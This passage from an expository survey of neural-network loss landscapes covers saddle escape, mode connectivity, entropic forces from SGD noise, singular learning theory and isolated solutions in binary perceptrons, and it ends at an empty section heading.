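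Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, worked out a complete example. A "student" network with p hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with p*, and each neuron squares its input. The student first adjusts the size of its weights, then sits on a plateau while the overlap between its neurons and the teacher's grows as exp(8t/(pp*)), where t is the learning rate times the number of examples per input dimension. With N input dimensions, the initial overlap is about 1/√N, so the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of N. The curvature confirms that the plateau is a saddle. Adding neurons to the student helped only modestly, because each neuron aligns with the teacher on its own and extra neurons mainly improve the chance that one of them starts well aligned.

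### Saddles with no downward curvature

The logarithm depends on the saddle having a direction of negative curvature, and some saddles have none. If several layers have very small weights, the loss can fall only when all of these layers grow together, and the curvature at zero is zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, illustrate this with a chain of layers that have one weight each. Suppose r of the layers start at the same small weight w and the others have weights that multiply to 1. Then w grows approximately as

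dw/dt = Γ·w^(r−1)

where Γ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the target. Solving this equation with Γ = 1 gives the time w takes to reach 0.1:

| Small layers r | Time from w = 0.001 | Time from w = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

When two layers start with small weights, halving those weights adds a constant to the escape time, as at an ordinary saddle. With three layers, the escape time roughly doubles, and with four it quadruples.

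Rawal and DeWeese prove the same scaling for networks of any fixed width with smooth activation functions and a single output. The number of small layers sets the power, and the total depth affects only a constant factor. In simulations, including some with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs, they fitted that constant at one starting scale and closely predicted the escape times at the others.

This is strong evidence that training can stall for a very long time even without a barrier, but the theory applies only to networks in which at least one layer starts with small weights. It also requires Γ to be above zero. In parity problems, no single input correlates with the answer, so Γ is zero and the formula gives no escape time.

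### Learning from saddle to saddle

A network that leaves one saddle may descend to another, which would explain why some loss curves fall in steps. For example, suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.3, and all its weights start at 0.001. While the weights are small, the ones that carry a feature of strength s grow as exp(st), where t is time. The stronger feature therefore emerges after about ln(1,000)/0.9 ≈ 8 units of time and the weaker one after about 23.

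The loss starts at 0.45 and drops to 0.045 when the network learns the stronger feature. By then the weights for the weaker feature have grown only from 0.001 to about 0.01. The network is now close to a second saddle, where the stronger feature is fitted perfectly and the loss can fall further only if the network learns the weaker one. The loss stays near 0.045 until the weights for the weaker feature are large enough to reduce it noticeably, then falls to zero.

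In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend this account to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a solution simple if a network with few hidden units could express it. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. Training moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones, and in linear networks each stage raises the rank of the matrix the network computes.

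There is an older reason to expect saddles at the simpler solutions. If a small network has zero gradient, then copying one of its neurons and dividing the output weight between the two copies gives a larger network that also has zero gradient. The best setting of the small network therefore usually becomes a saddle in the larger one, because the two copies' weights can now diverge.

For deep nonlinear networks, theory covers the first escape much better than the later ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how a network with small weights leaves the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of two in layer 16. One singular value therefore dominates in each deeper layer, and the network starts with something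 close to a single feature.

This feature need not be one a person would pick out. Rawal and DeWeese found that if the target combines several nonlinear features and the network has a single output, the overlaps with all of them grow together in fixed proportions during the first escape, so the picture of one feature per stage does not directly apply to such networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), establishing saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run is still an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

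A way down may also lead past the solution that people want. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) studied a network with two hidden neurons that learns a simple curve from noisy measurements. They describe three phases of training: a plateau near a saddle, a period close to the true curve, and a final descent to a solution that fits the noise. The network has a way down at every stage, but the final descent makes the result worse. They prove that, with noisy data, the settings that reproduce the true curve almost never have zero gradient on the training loss, so gradient descent cannot settle there.

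### Channels that look like minima

Some slopes are so slight that they are easy to mistake for a minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) used very accurate numerical solvers to follow gradient descent in small networks. Many runs that seemed to have converged were still moving along channels in which the loss fell extremely slowly. In each channel, the input weights of two or more neurons were becoming equal, while their output weights had opposite signs and grew without limit in magnitude.

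These networks are approximating a function that finite weights cannot express exactly. Take two neurons with activation function σ, give them output weights 1/(2h) and −1/(2h), and shift their inputs by h in opposite directions. Together they compute

[σ(x + h) − σ(x − h)]/(2h)

which approaches the derivative σ′(x) as h shrinks. Halving h doubles the output weights and cuts the remaining error to about a quarter. Each further improvement is therefore smaller and requires a longer journey through parameter space. With many inputs, the pair of neurons ends up computing a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the inputs by σ′.

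A substantial share of runs started from ordinary random weights ended in such channels, and more did so when the target function was rough. This supports the claim that apparent minima often have a way down. But these runs ended with about the same losses as those that stopped at ordinary minima, so continuing down a channel probably reduces the loss only a little.

Martinelli and colleagues also found that very small networks often get stuck in true local minima, with no way down. Some stretches of the zero-gradient lines created by copying a neuron are minima rather than saddles. In networks with one to five hidden neurons, one output and no bias terms, between 10% and 30% of runs ended on such a stretch. Almost all of these minima disappeared when the researchers added biases. Other runs stopped at minima that did not involve copied neurons.

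### Finding a path between two trained networks

For large networks, the main evidence comes from searches for low-loss paths. The chain of networks that Draxler and colleagues built between A and B is a form of the nudged elastic band, which chemists developed to find how a molecule gets from one stable shape to another. In the simplest version, springs join the points of the chain while each point slides downhill. Ordinary springs cause trouble here. If they are too weak, the points slide off the high part of the path, which is the part that matters, and if they are too stiff, the chain cuts corners and misses the lowest pass. The method avoids both problems by letting the loss move each point only sideways and using the springs only to control the spacing. The version that Draxler and colleagues used goes as follows:

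1. Place a few intermediate networks at equal distances on the straight line from A to B.
2. At each one, compute the gradient of the loss and remove the part that points along the chain.
3. Move each network a step downhill along what remains, then space the networks evenly again. This spacing step replaces the springs.
4. After a thousand or more such steps, measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. Insert new networks where it rises well above the value expected from the neighbours.
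5. Repeat the whole cycle 14 times, lowering the learning rate along the way.

The search can end on a path whose peak loss is higher than necessary. If the path from network A to network C has a high peak, a detour through a third network B may have a lower one. The detour's peak is the higher of the peaks on the paths from A to B and from B to C. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each type and used such detours to replace the worst paths.

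The peaks were lowest, relative to the loss of an untrained network, in deep networks on CIFAR-10, the easier image set. For a 40-layer DenseNet, the training loss on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.0008 at the ends of the paths and 0.0046 at the peak. During ordinary training, the loss did not drop below this peak until epoch 205 of 266. Accuracy on new images also held up along the paths. In the deep networks, the error rate rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder set, which has a hundred classes. The networks at the two ends misclassified different images, so they were not copies of each other.

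Whether these peaks are negligible depends on what they are compared with. On the harder set, a 56-layer network's loss rose sevenfold along the path, from 0.043 at the ends to 0.298 at the peak, which is still small beside the 4.6 of an untrained network. In Mori and colleagues' formula, the escape time depends on the ratio of the peak loss to the loss at the ends, so with B/(ηh) = 100, as in the earlier example, a sevenfold rise would lengthen the escape time by a factor of about 10⁸⁴. The true barrier may be much lower, since the path gives only an upper bound, but minibatch noise could still fail to carry a network over a path that looks flat on the scale of an untrained network's loss.

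Garipov and colleagues found similar paths independently, using a simpler method, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018). They joined A to B by a curve with one adjustable bend θ, for example

(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²B, for t from 0 to 1

and trained θ to lower the average loss along the curve. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, went beyond single curves and found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduced a method that moves the network from A to B a few layers at a time. It worked on nine families of image classifier and, with enough computing time, reached lower peaks than earlier methods.

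All of these searches used classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches pictures with captions. At each step, their algorithm moves some layers slightly towards B and rescales the weights to keep their variance constant. It then retrains the network until the loss is low again.

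For NanoCLIP, the nudged elastic band gave a path with a peak loss of 6.69, while the new method kept the loss below 0.09. Anyone who had tried only the older method might have concluded that there was a high barrier. But the comparison was uneven, because the elastic band had 13 points and the new path had thousands. Images from the diffusion model were also generally worse in the middle of its path than at the ends, although the training loss was about the same, so a low loss did not guarantee good output.

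Spare capacity may explain why such paths exist. Draxler and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The neurons have different roles, and if they swap roles gradually, the network must misclassify at least one input along the way. A third neuron allows the swap without errors. It copies one of the two neurons and takes over its output, so the original neuron can change without affecting the answer. The original neuron then takes over the second neuron's role, which frees the second neuron to take over the third's.

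*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) proves a version of this idea for dropout-stable networks. A network is dropout-stable if switching off at least half of the units in its hidden layers and rescaling the rest barely changes its loss. Any two such networks are joined by a path along which the loss rises only slightly above that of the worse network.

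### Whether these paths help training find missed solutions

All of the path searches connected pairs of successful networks, so they did not test whether a failed run has a similar connection to a successful one.

The searches also used information that is not available during training. For the diffusion model, Yao and colleagues' algorithm took 16,400 steps, each beginning with a push towards B, and the direction of that push could not be set without knowing B. The loss is nearly level along the path, so its gradient barely indicates where B lies, and noise may even drive training back towards the ends. A low-loss path is therefore evidence against a barrier, but not evidence that gradient descent would follow the path.

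The theorem about dropout-stable networks goes further because it does not require either network to be good. If a failed network and a successful one can each do without half of their units, no high barrier separates them. But the path between them builds the successful network inside units that are switched off. While those units are off, changing their input weights has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent would not build the network there.

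In one experiment, training failed to reach a good region that seems to be connected. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 97). They found paths between independently trained networks that had learned the task, along which loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% over all 9,409 sums. They conjecture that the good solutions form a single connected region. They then trained on about half of the sums, always keeping a + b and b + a either both in the training set or both outside it. In ten runs with different random seeds, the networks fitted the training set but stayed poor on the remaining sums. The same training procedure eventually reached high accuracy on the unseen sums when the split into halves was random.

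The solutions that training missed fit every sum, so they also have a low loss on the training half. The failure shows that training may not reach any good solutions even when they are connected, but it does not show that a barrier was in the way. A random half includes about three quarters of the pairs in at least one order, while the symmetric half includes only about half of them, so the training data may have contained too little information to favour the general rule. Tian and colleagues did not look for a path from a network that had only memorised to one that had generalised.

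Bai and colleagues' failed and successful multiplication networks would make a good test. A path between them on which the loss never rose above that of the failed network would prove that the failed network was not behind a barrier. A search that found no such path would be inconclusive, since the elastic band failed to find a low-loss path on NanoCLIP even though one existed.

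## The view that volume and noise decide where training stays

A low-loss path can join two networks even if noisy training almost never takes it. On the volume view, this is because the path narrows along the way, which pushes training back towards wider regions with a strength that can be calculated.

### The entropic force

The simplest example is a valley with two parameters and the loss

L(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

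The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The function g(y) is the curvature across the valley, so the valley is narrow where g is large. Without noise, gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches on the floor.

Thermal noise at temperature T makes x fluctuate around zero with variance T/g(y). Whenever x is away from zero, the loss also slopes along the valley, and this slope pushes y with a force of −½g′(y)x². If x fluctuates much faster than y moves, only the average of x² matters:

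average force on y = −½T·g′(y)/g(y)

A hill of height ½T·ln g(y) would exert the same force. Physicists call this kind of force entropic because it comes from the number of available states, not from a difference in energy.

Di Carlo and colleagues give the height as T·ln g(y) instead of ½T·ln g(y), because they lose the factor of ½ when they differentiate the loss. The ½ belongs there because, at equilibrium, the chance of finding the network at y is proportional to the width of the valley, 1/√g, which equals exp(−½ ln g). Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives a force that also agrees with the ½. Leaving it out doubles every entropic barrier but does not affect the rest of Di Carlo and colleagues' argument.

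The contributions from stiff directions add up. If 1,000 directions each double in curvature along the valley, the effective height rises by ½T × 1,000 × ln 2, or about 347T, even though the loss on the valley floor does not rise. Each doubling narrows the valley by a factor of √2 in that direction, so its cross-section shrinks by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

Temperature affects an entropic barrier differently from a rise in the loss. On a level valley floor, the barrier is 347 times the temperature, so the waiting time contains the same factor of exp(347) at every noise level, and more noise only makes the network wander faster. If the loss also falls by 0.01 over the stretch where the 1,000 curvatures double, the effective height changes by 347T − 0.01. The network then drifts down the valley when the temperature T is below about 0.00003, but has to climb when T is higher. The prediction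 that noise prolongs a plateau therefore holds for a valley that narrows as it descends, but not for a level one.

Noise can also bring networks at different solutions closer together. In the network that computes w₁w₂x, with loss (1 − w₁w₂)², a curve of zero loss joins the solutions (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). The curvature across this curve is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is about 200 at both points but only 4 at (1, 1). Thermal noise would push networks from both ends towards the middle, where the valley is wider. Whether noise confines a network depends on where the valley is narrow, which has to be measured.

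### What minibatch noise changes

Minibatch noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature, which changes the force along the valley. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (Wei and Schwab, 2019) derives this force for noise whose variance is proportional to the curvature. The fluctuations across the valley then have variance η/(2B) regardless of the curvature. The effective height is η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures, whereas with thermal noise it is ½T times the sum of their logarithms. SGD therefore moves along the valley, on average, toward a smaller sum of curvatures.

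An entropic barrier may be even harder to cross when the noise is proportional to the curvature. Thermal noise is as strong along the valley floor as across it, so it occasionally carries a network against the drift. Curvature-proportional noise almost vanishes along a flat floor, which leaves little to oppose the drift. However, minibatch noise fades as the loss approaches zero, and the entropic force fades with it.

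The argument assumes that SGD moves along a connected valley. Wei and Schwab checked this for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. From many points along each training run, they switched off the noise and let gradient descent continue until the loss was about 0.005. They then joined successive end points with straight lines, adding intermediate points where necessary, and found that the loss stayed low along these lines after the first few epochs of training. The loss on new images varied along the valley, so the network generalised better in some parts of it than in others.

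Moving along a valley is slow, but much faster than crossing a barrier. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), SGD with a small learning rate η takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach a set of connected minima and 1/η² steps to drift a noticeable distance along it. Leaving the basin takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η. At η = 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the landscape, these figures are 100, 10,000 and about 10⁴³ steps.

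The drift can lead training to a solution that noiseless descent misses. Li and colleagues studied a linear model with d inputs, only κ of which affect the output, and wrote each of its coefficients as a difference of two squares. They added random errors to the labels during training, so the noise did not vanish when the model fitted the data. The drift moved the weights toward the true model, so SGD found it from any starting point, using a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d. Plain gradient descent from large starting weights needed a number proportional to d.

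The finite step size of SGD also influences where training goes. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that SGD with learning rate η behaves approximately like smooth descent on the loss plus η/4 times the average squared minibatch gradient. This extra term tends to equalise the size of the gradients across layers. Ziyin and colleagues argue that it can lead to sharper solutions as well as flatter ones, so noise tends to favour flat regions but does not always do so.

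### Networks that drift back along a low-loss path

Di Carlo and colleagues tested entropic confinement in Wide ResNet-16-4, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained copies from different random starts for 200 epochs and connected pairs using the nudged elastic band method. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends, so there was no loss barrier. But the curvature rose steeply away from the ends, both in the direction of greatest curvature and summed over all directions.

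Searching for a path lowers the loss of the intermediate networks, and the lower loss alone might make them sharper. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss drops only between the end of the path and the first few intermediate networks. Further into the path, the loss stays about level while the curvature keeps rising.

They then placed networks at various points on one path and trained them with SGD, using a learning rate of 0.02 and minibatches of 16. After every 15 steps, they moved each network back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted to the nearer and flatter end, and those that started farther from that end took longer. They moved uphill on the last stretch, since the loss is higher at the end than just inside it.

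The networks returned faster when training was noisier, as expected if an entropic force drives the return. Smaller minibatches and higher learning rates both sped up the return, even after allowing for the longer steps that a higher learning rate produces. The return time grew roughly exponentially with minibatch size, whereas the simple theory predicts proportional growth on a level path. The uphill stretch could explain some of the difference, because a weak entropic force moves networks uphill only slowly. Networks trained with momentum or the Adam optimiser also returned faster than those trained with plain SGD.

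Instability could also explain the effect of learning rate. In a direction of curvature g, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement x by 1 − ηg. If g is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x grows in magnitude with every step and the network leaves the narrow region even without noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes how full-batch descent tends to move into sharper regions until its largest curvature reaches 2/η. This limit is 100 at a learning rate of 0.02 and lower at higher rates. It does not depend on minibatch size, so the effect of minibatch size is cleaner evidence for an entropic force.

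The experiment also depended on moving the networks back to the path. When Di Carlo and colleagues left this out, the networks wandered off in other directions instead of returning to the ends. Projecting them back after every step would have removed the force, which arises only while a network is displaced sideways from the path, so projecting every 15 steps was a compromise. The experiment shows that noise produces a force along the path towards its ends, but not that this force confines a network that is free to move in every direction.

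The drift experiment also used more noise than is typical of late training. The networks at the ends of the path had finished training with a learning rate of 0.00016 and minibatches of 256. Even if the momentum in that training counts as a tenfold increase in the learning rate, the noise in the drift experiment was about 200 times stronger. The force would be far weaker at the noise level where training ended.

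The elastic band method searches for paths with low loss and ignores curvature, so other paths between the same two networks may be wider. The narrowing along the path it finds therefore gives only an upper bound on the entropic barrier between them. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of path could bias their results, but they found a similar rise in curvature on straight paths obtained in a different way.

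Di Carlo and colleagues trained one network for k epochs and then made copies, each of which saw the remaining training data in a different order. When k was small, there was a high loss barrier on the straight line between two finished copies. This barrier shrank quickly as k increased, but the bump in curvature persisted. The pattern held for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and for 20- and 110-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. They infer that loss barriers matter more early in training and entropic barriers matter more later. However, they compared the two by the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on each line, which does not measure how strongly either barrier would hold a network. Depending on the temperature, a threefold rise in a loss of 0.001 could matter more or less than a small rise in thousands of curvatures.

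Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may keep trained networks away from solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. The same barriers could also keep a network with a poor solution from reaching a good one. Their path search, like the others, connected only successful networks, so it tested neither possibility.

### Volume in Bayesian terms

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes the same competition between loss and volume for a learner that follows Bayes' rule. This learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of moving from one setting to another. It starts with the prior, and after n examples it multiplies the prior probability of each setting θ by exp(−nL(θ)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The number of examples acts as an inverse temperature, so the posterior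 concentrates on settings with lower loss as n grows.

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Settings whose loss is well over 1/n above the lowest loss L in the region contribute almost nothing. If the volume with loss within ε of L shrinks as ε^λ, the settings that count occupy a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The region's weight is then about exp(−nL)·n^(−λ), and

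free energy ≈ nL + λ·ln n

The exponent λ, which also appears in Wang and Zhu's escape formula, is called the learning coefficient. This approximation omits terms that grow more slowly with n. One of them is half the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, which equals the entropic height from the valley example divided by the temperature.

Suppose that region A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 20, while region B has a loss of 0.005 and λ = 60. B fits better, but the volume of good settings in it shrinks much faster:

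| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 284 | 603 |
| 50,000 | 716 | 899 |
| 91,400 | 1,142 | 1,142 |
| 200,000 | 2,244 | 1,732 |

A holds nearly all the probability until about 91,000 examples, and B holds nearly all of it afterwards. The switch is abrupt because, near the crossing, another 1,000 examples multiply the odds in favour of B by about 100. The crossing point is less certain, since a difference of 50 in the neglected terms would move it by about 11,000 examples.

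This calculation compares A and B at a fixed n and ignores what lies between them. The two regions could be far apart in parameter space, with a high barrier between them, and neither free energy would change. The posterior moves from A to B because each new example updates the probability of every point in parameter space at once. But a network that has to get from A to B in small steps may take far longer than any training run, or never get there.

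*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the related point that where training ends up depends on the order of two limits. If noisy training runs forever and the noise is then reduced to zero, the network settles in the region with the lowest free energy. If the noise goes to zero first, the network can stay stuck wherever gradient descent takes it, however long training runs. Real training lies between these limits because it has some noise and a finite number of steps. How close it comes to the Bayesian answer depends on how long the network takes to escape the regions where it gets stuck.

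When the regions are connected at zero loss, noise can carry a network to the one with the lower λ. Larsson studied this process under thermal noise. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero on both axes. Near the x₁-axis, away from the crossing, the width of the region with loss below ε shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ = ½. Near the x₂-axis it shrinks as ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. A network that starts on the x₁-axis drifts towards the crossing, with a force that grows without limit as it approaches, and then stays on the x₂-axis. In general, Larsson's equations describe a network that moves to regions of lower λ until it reaches the region with the lowest λ it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. He has not yet proved that the noisy dynamics converge to this description, and his method requires smooth activation functions and noise that is equal in all directions.

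### A Bayesian transition that SGD did not make

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of learning in a network small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, from two hidden units. Its weights assign each input an arrow in a plane, and in the solutions it finds, the arrows point to the corners of regular polygons. A pentagon represents only five of the inputs, while a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.0482 against 0.0687) but a higher λ (8.5 against 7), because it fixes three more parameters, each of which adds a half to λ.

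The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and found the switch between 600 and 700. The theory therefore worked well for Bayesian learning, even though the formula is exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity.

They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting either near a square or from random samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the same polygons that dominate the posterior. Each time the loss fell, the estimated λ rose. No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although with 1,000 examples the hexagon held more of the posterior than the pentagon did.

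Some runs did leave the pentagon, but they moved to a variant that adds a constant positive guess for the neglected input. This variant has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.0618), so the two main terms of the free energy favour the hexagon at every sample size. Something other than volume and loss must have decided which way SGD went. Chen and colleagues suggest that the hexagon may be too far away or behind a high barrier, or that the transition may be possible but very improbable at each step. They did not measure the path between the two, which would be an easy test in a network with 18 parameters.

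They conclude that transitions in training and Bayesian transitions have no necessary relation. Their weaker proposal, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, is that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian one, but some Bayesian transitions never happen in training. Most of the transitions they saw fit this hypothesis, and for two the analysis was inconclusive. If the hypothesis is right, free energy helps to list the transitions that might happen in training, but not to predict when they will happen or whether training will get stuck.

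Later experiments support the same limited use of the theory. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agent had to find cheese in a grid, and the cheese was most often in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed straight for the corner, and finally went directly to the cheese wherever it was. Its performance and the estimated λ both jumped at each change. The theory predicts this order as the number of examples grows, but the experiment tracked changes over training steps. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes the resemblance to an "as-yet-unknown principle" that would connect the two.

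### Whether SGD samples as a Bayesian would

The missing principle would be simple if SGD sampled from the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that SGD with a constant learning rate can do so approximately if its settings are chosen suitably. But *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) noted that the match requires noise that is equal in all directions and constant during training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) needs a similar assumption, that the noise varies slowly with the parameters. Mori and colleagues found that the noise is proportional to the loss, which counts against this assumption whenever the loss changes substantially.

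Even within a single valley, a Bayesian sampler spreads differently from training whose noise is proportional to the curvature. The sampler's variance in a direction of curvature g is 1/(ng), so it is a hundred times smaller in a direction with a hundred times the curvature. With noise proportional to the curvature, the variance is η/(2B) in both directions.

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) measured the average training loss U and the entropy S of the weights at a range of fixed learning rates, and found that SGD behaves as if it minimised U − TS, with a temperature T that rises with the learning rate. The paper infers T from the same measurements, so the result is a useful description of where SGD settles but a weaker test than predicting T in advance.

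Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD finds the same functions as a Bayesian sampler, even if it reaches different parameters. For each of several small classification tasks, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, recorded the labels that each network gave to a fixed set of test examples, and counted how often each pattern of labels occurred. They then estimated how often the same pattern would occur if one drew random weights and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely, although the Bayesian probabilities of different patterns varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The agreement was not exact, and the choice of optimiser and minibatch size made small differences.

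This supports the importance of volume but provides little evidence about whether noise holds a network in place. In most of these experiments, Mingard and colleagues stopped training as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, so it had no time to drift. They counted how many random starts led to each function, which measures the size of its basin. A function with a large basin can attract most runs even if no run moves from one basin to another.

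Noise may also move the weights more slowly late in training than the Bayesian picture requires. In ordinary diffusion, moving twice as far takes four times as long. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, found that the weights of several networks moved more slowly than this late in training. They modelled training as diffusion through a porous material, in which narrow pores slow particles down. In their account, SGD settles locally into an altered version of the posterior that gives more probability to the regions SGD can reach.

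The strong form of the volume view is that, apart from the loss, relative volume is the main factor deciding which networks training produces. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls this the volume hypothesis. Earlier tests of it gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that it generalised worse than one trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and estimated that typical networks that fit the data often generalised as well as trained ones.

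Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, set out to explain the disagreement by testing training sets of intermediate size. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so that volume became a matter of counting networks. Their three networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, far too many to list every combination, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and the strength of the correction needed to visit all of them equally gives the number of networks with each. The longest runs took more than three weeks. These are the results for the simplest network on MNIST:

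| Training examples | Test accuracy of a typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient training shrank as the training set grew, here and in most of the other cases. Volume therefore becomes a better guide with more data, although Pakman and colleagues tested no more than 600 examples, and networks with continuous weights may differ. Minibatch noise doesn't explain the advantage in this table, because full-batch descent did better than SGD at every training-set size. With 30 examples, gradient descent found networks twice as accurate as the typical one, and such networks are very rare among those that fit the training data. So training can reach a solution with a small volume if a slope leads to it.

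## The view that some solutions are too rare or isolated to find

On the rarity view, training misses a good solution when the optimizer has no useful slope to follow, which can happen for three reasons. The solution may be isolated, surrounded by parameter settings that perform badly. It may have good neighbours but occupy so little volume that a random start almost never lands near it. Or the gradient may contain almost no information about where the solution lies, even if a downhill path to it exists.

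### A neuron whose solutions are nearly all isolated

The standard model of isolated solutions is the symmetric binary perceptron, a single neuron with N weights that are each either +1 or −1. It receives M random patterns, each a list of N numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its output for a pattern is the weighted sum of those numbers divided by √N. A setting of the weights is a solution if every output lies between −κ and κ, where κ is a fixed threshold. The loss is the number of outputs outside this range. The difficulty of the task depends on κ and on α = M/N, the number of constraints per weight.

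A short calculation gives the largest α at which solutions exist. For any fixed setting, each output is itself a standard normal number, so it falls within the range with a probability p, which is 0.683 for κ = 1. There are 2^N settings and αN patterns, so

expected number of solutions = 2^N · p^(αN)

As N grows, this number shrinks to zero if α is above −1/log₂ p, which is about 1.816 for κ = 1. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) credits Perkins and Xu, and Abbe, Li and Sly, with proving that large networks almost certainly have solutions at every lower α.

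With 10,000 weights and α = 1, there are about 10¹³⁵⁰ solutions, but nearly all of them are isolated. Flipping one weight changes each output by about 2/√N, or 0.02. In a typical solution, many outputs lie very close to the edges of the permitted range because nothing keeps them away. A single flip pushes about 57 of the 10,000 outputs out of range on average. The chance that it pushes none out is about e⁻⁵⁷, or 10⁻²⁵, and there are only 10,000 flips to try. Flipping several weights at once offers more choices but also breaks more constraints. The same kind of calculation rules out any other solution that differs from a typical one in fewer than about 1% of the weights.

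*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares this landscape to a golf course, where the ground around a hole doesn't slope toward it. Standard Monte Carlo searches, which flip weights at random and usually reject flips that raise the loss, get stuck in this landscape. Yet many simple learning algorithms find solutions to perceptron problems efficiently.

### Rare solutions that have neighbours

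The algorithms succeed because they find atypical solutions. Suppose all of a solution's outputs lie within ±0.85, while the threshold is 1. With 10,000 weights, flipping one weight almost never moves an output by more than 0.12, so it remains a solution whichever weight flips. Such solutions exist at α = 1, but they make up about one in 10⁵²⁷ of all solutions. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) shows that solutions with such a margin can have exponentially many others around them. According to *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019), every algorithm that works well ends in one of the large, rare clusters.

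Isolation of the typical solution therefore does not make a problem hard, but rare clusters do not guarantee that it is easy. For any α below the limit of 1.816, there are solutions whose outputs stay within a threshold slightly below 1, and in a large enough network these remain solutions after any single weight is flipped. As Gamarnik and colleagues recount, Abbe, Li and Sly proved a stronger result, that at every such α some solutions form a connected cluster stretching across a fixed fraction of the weights. Known algorithms still fail well below the limit, so a lack of clusters cannot be the reason.

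### The overlap gap

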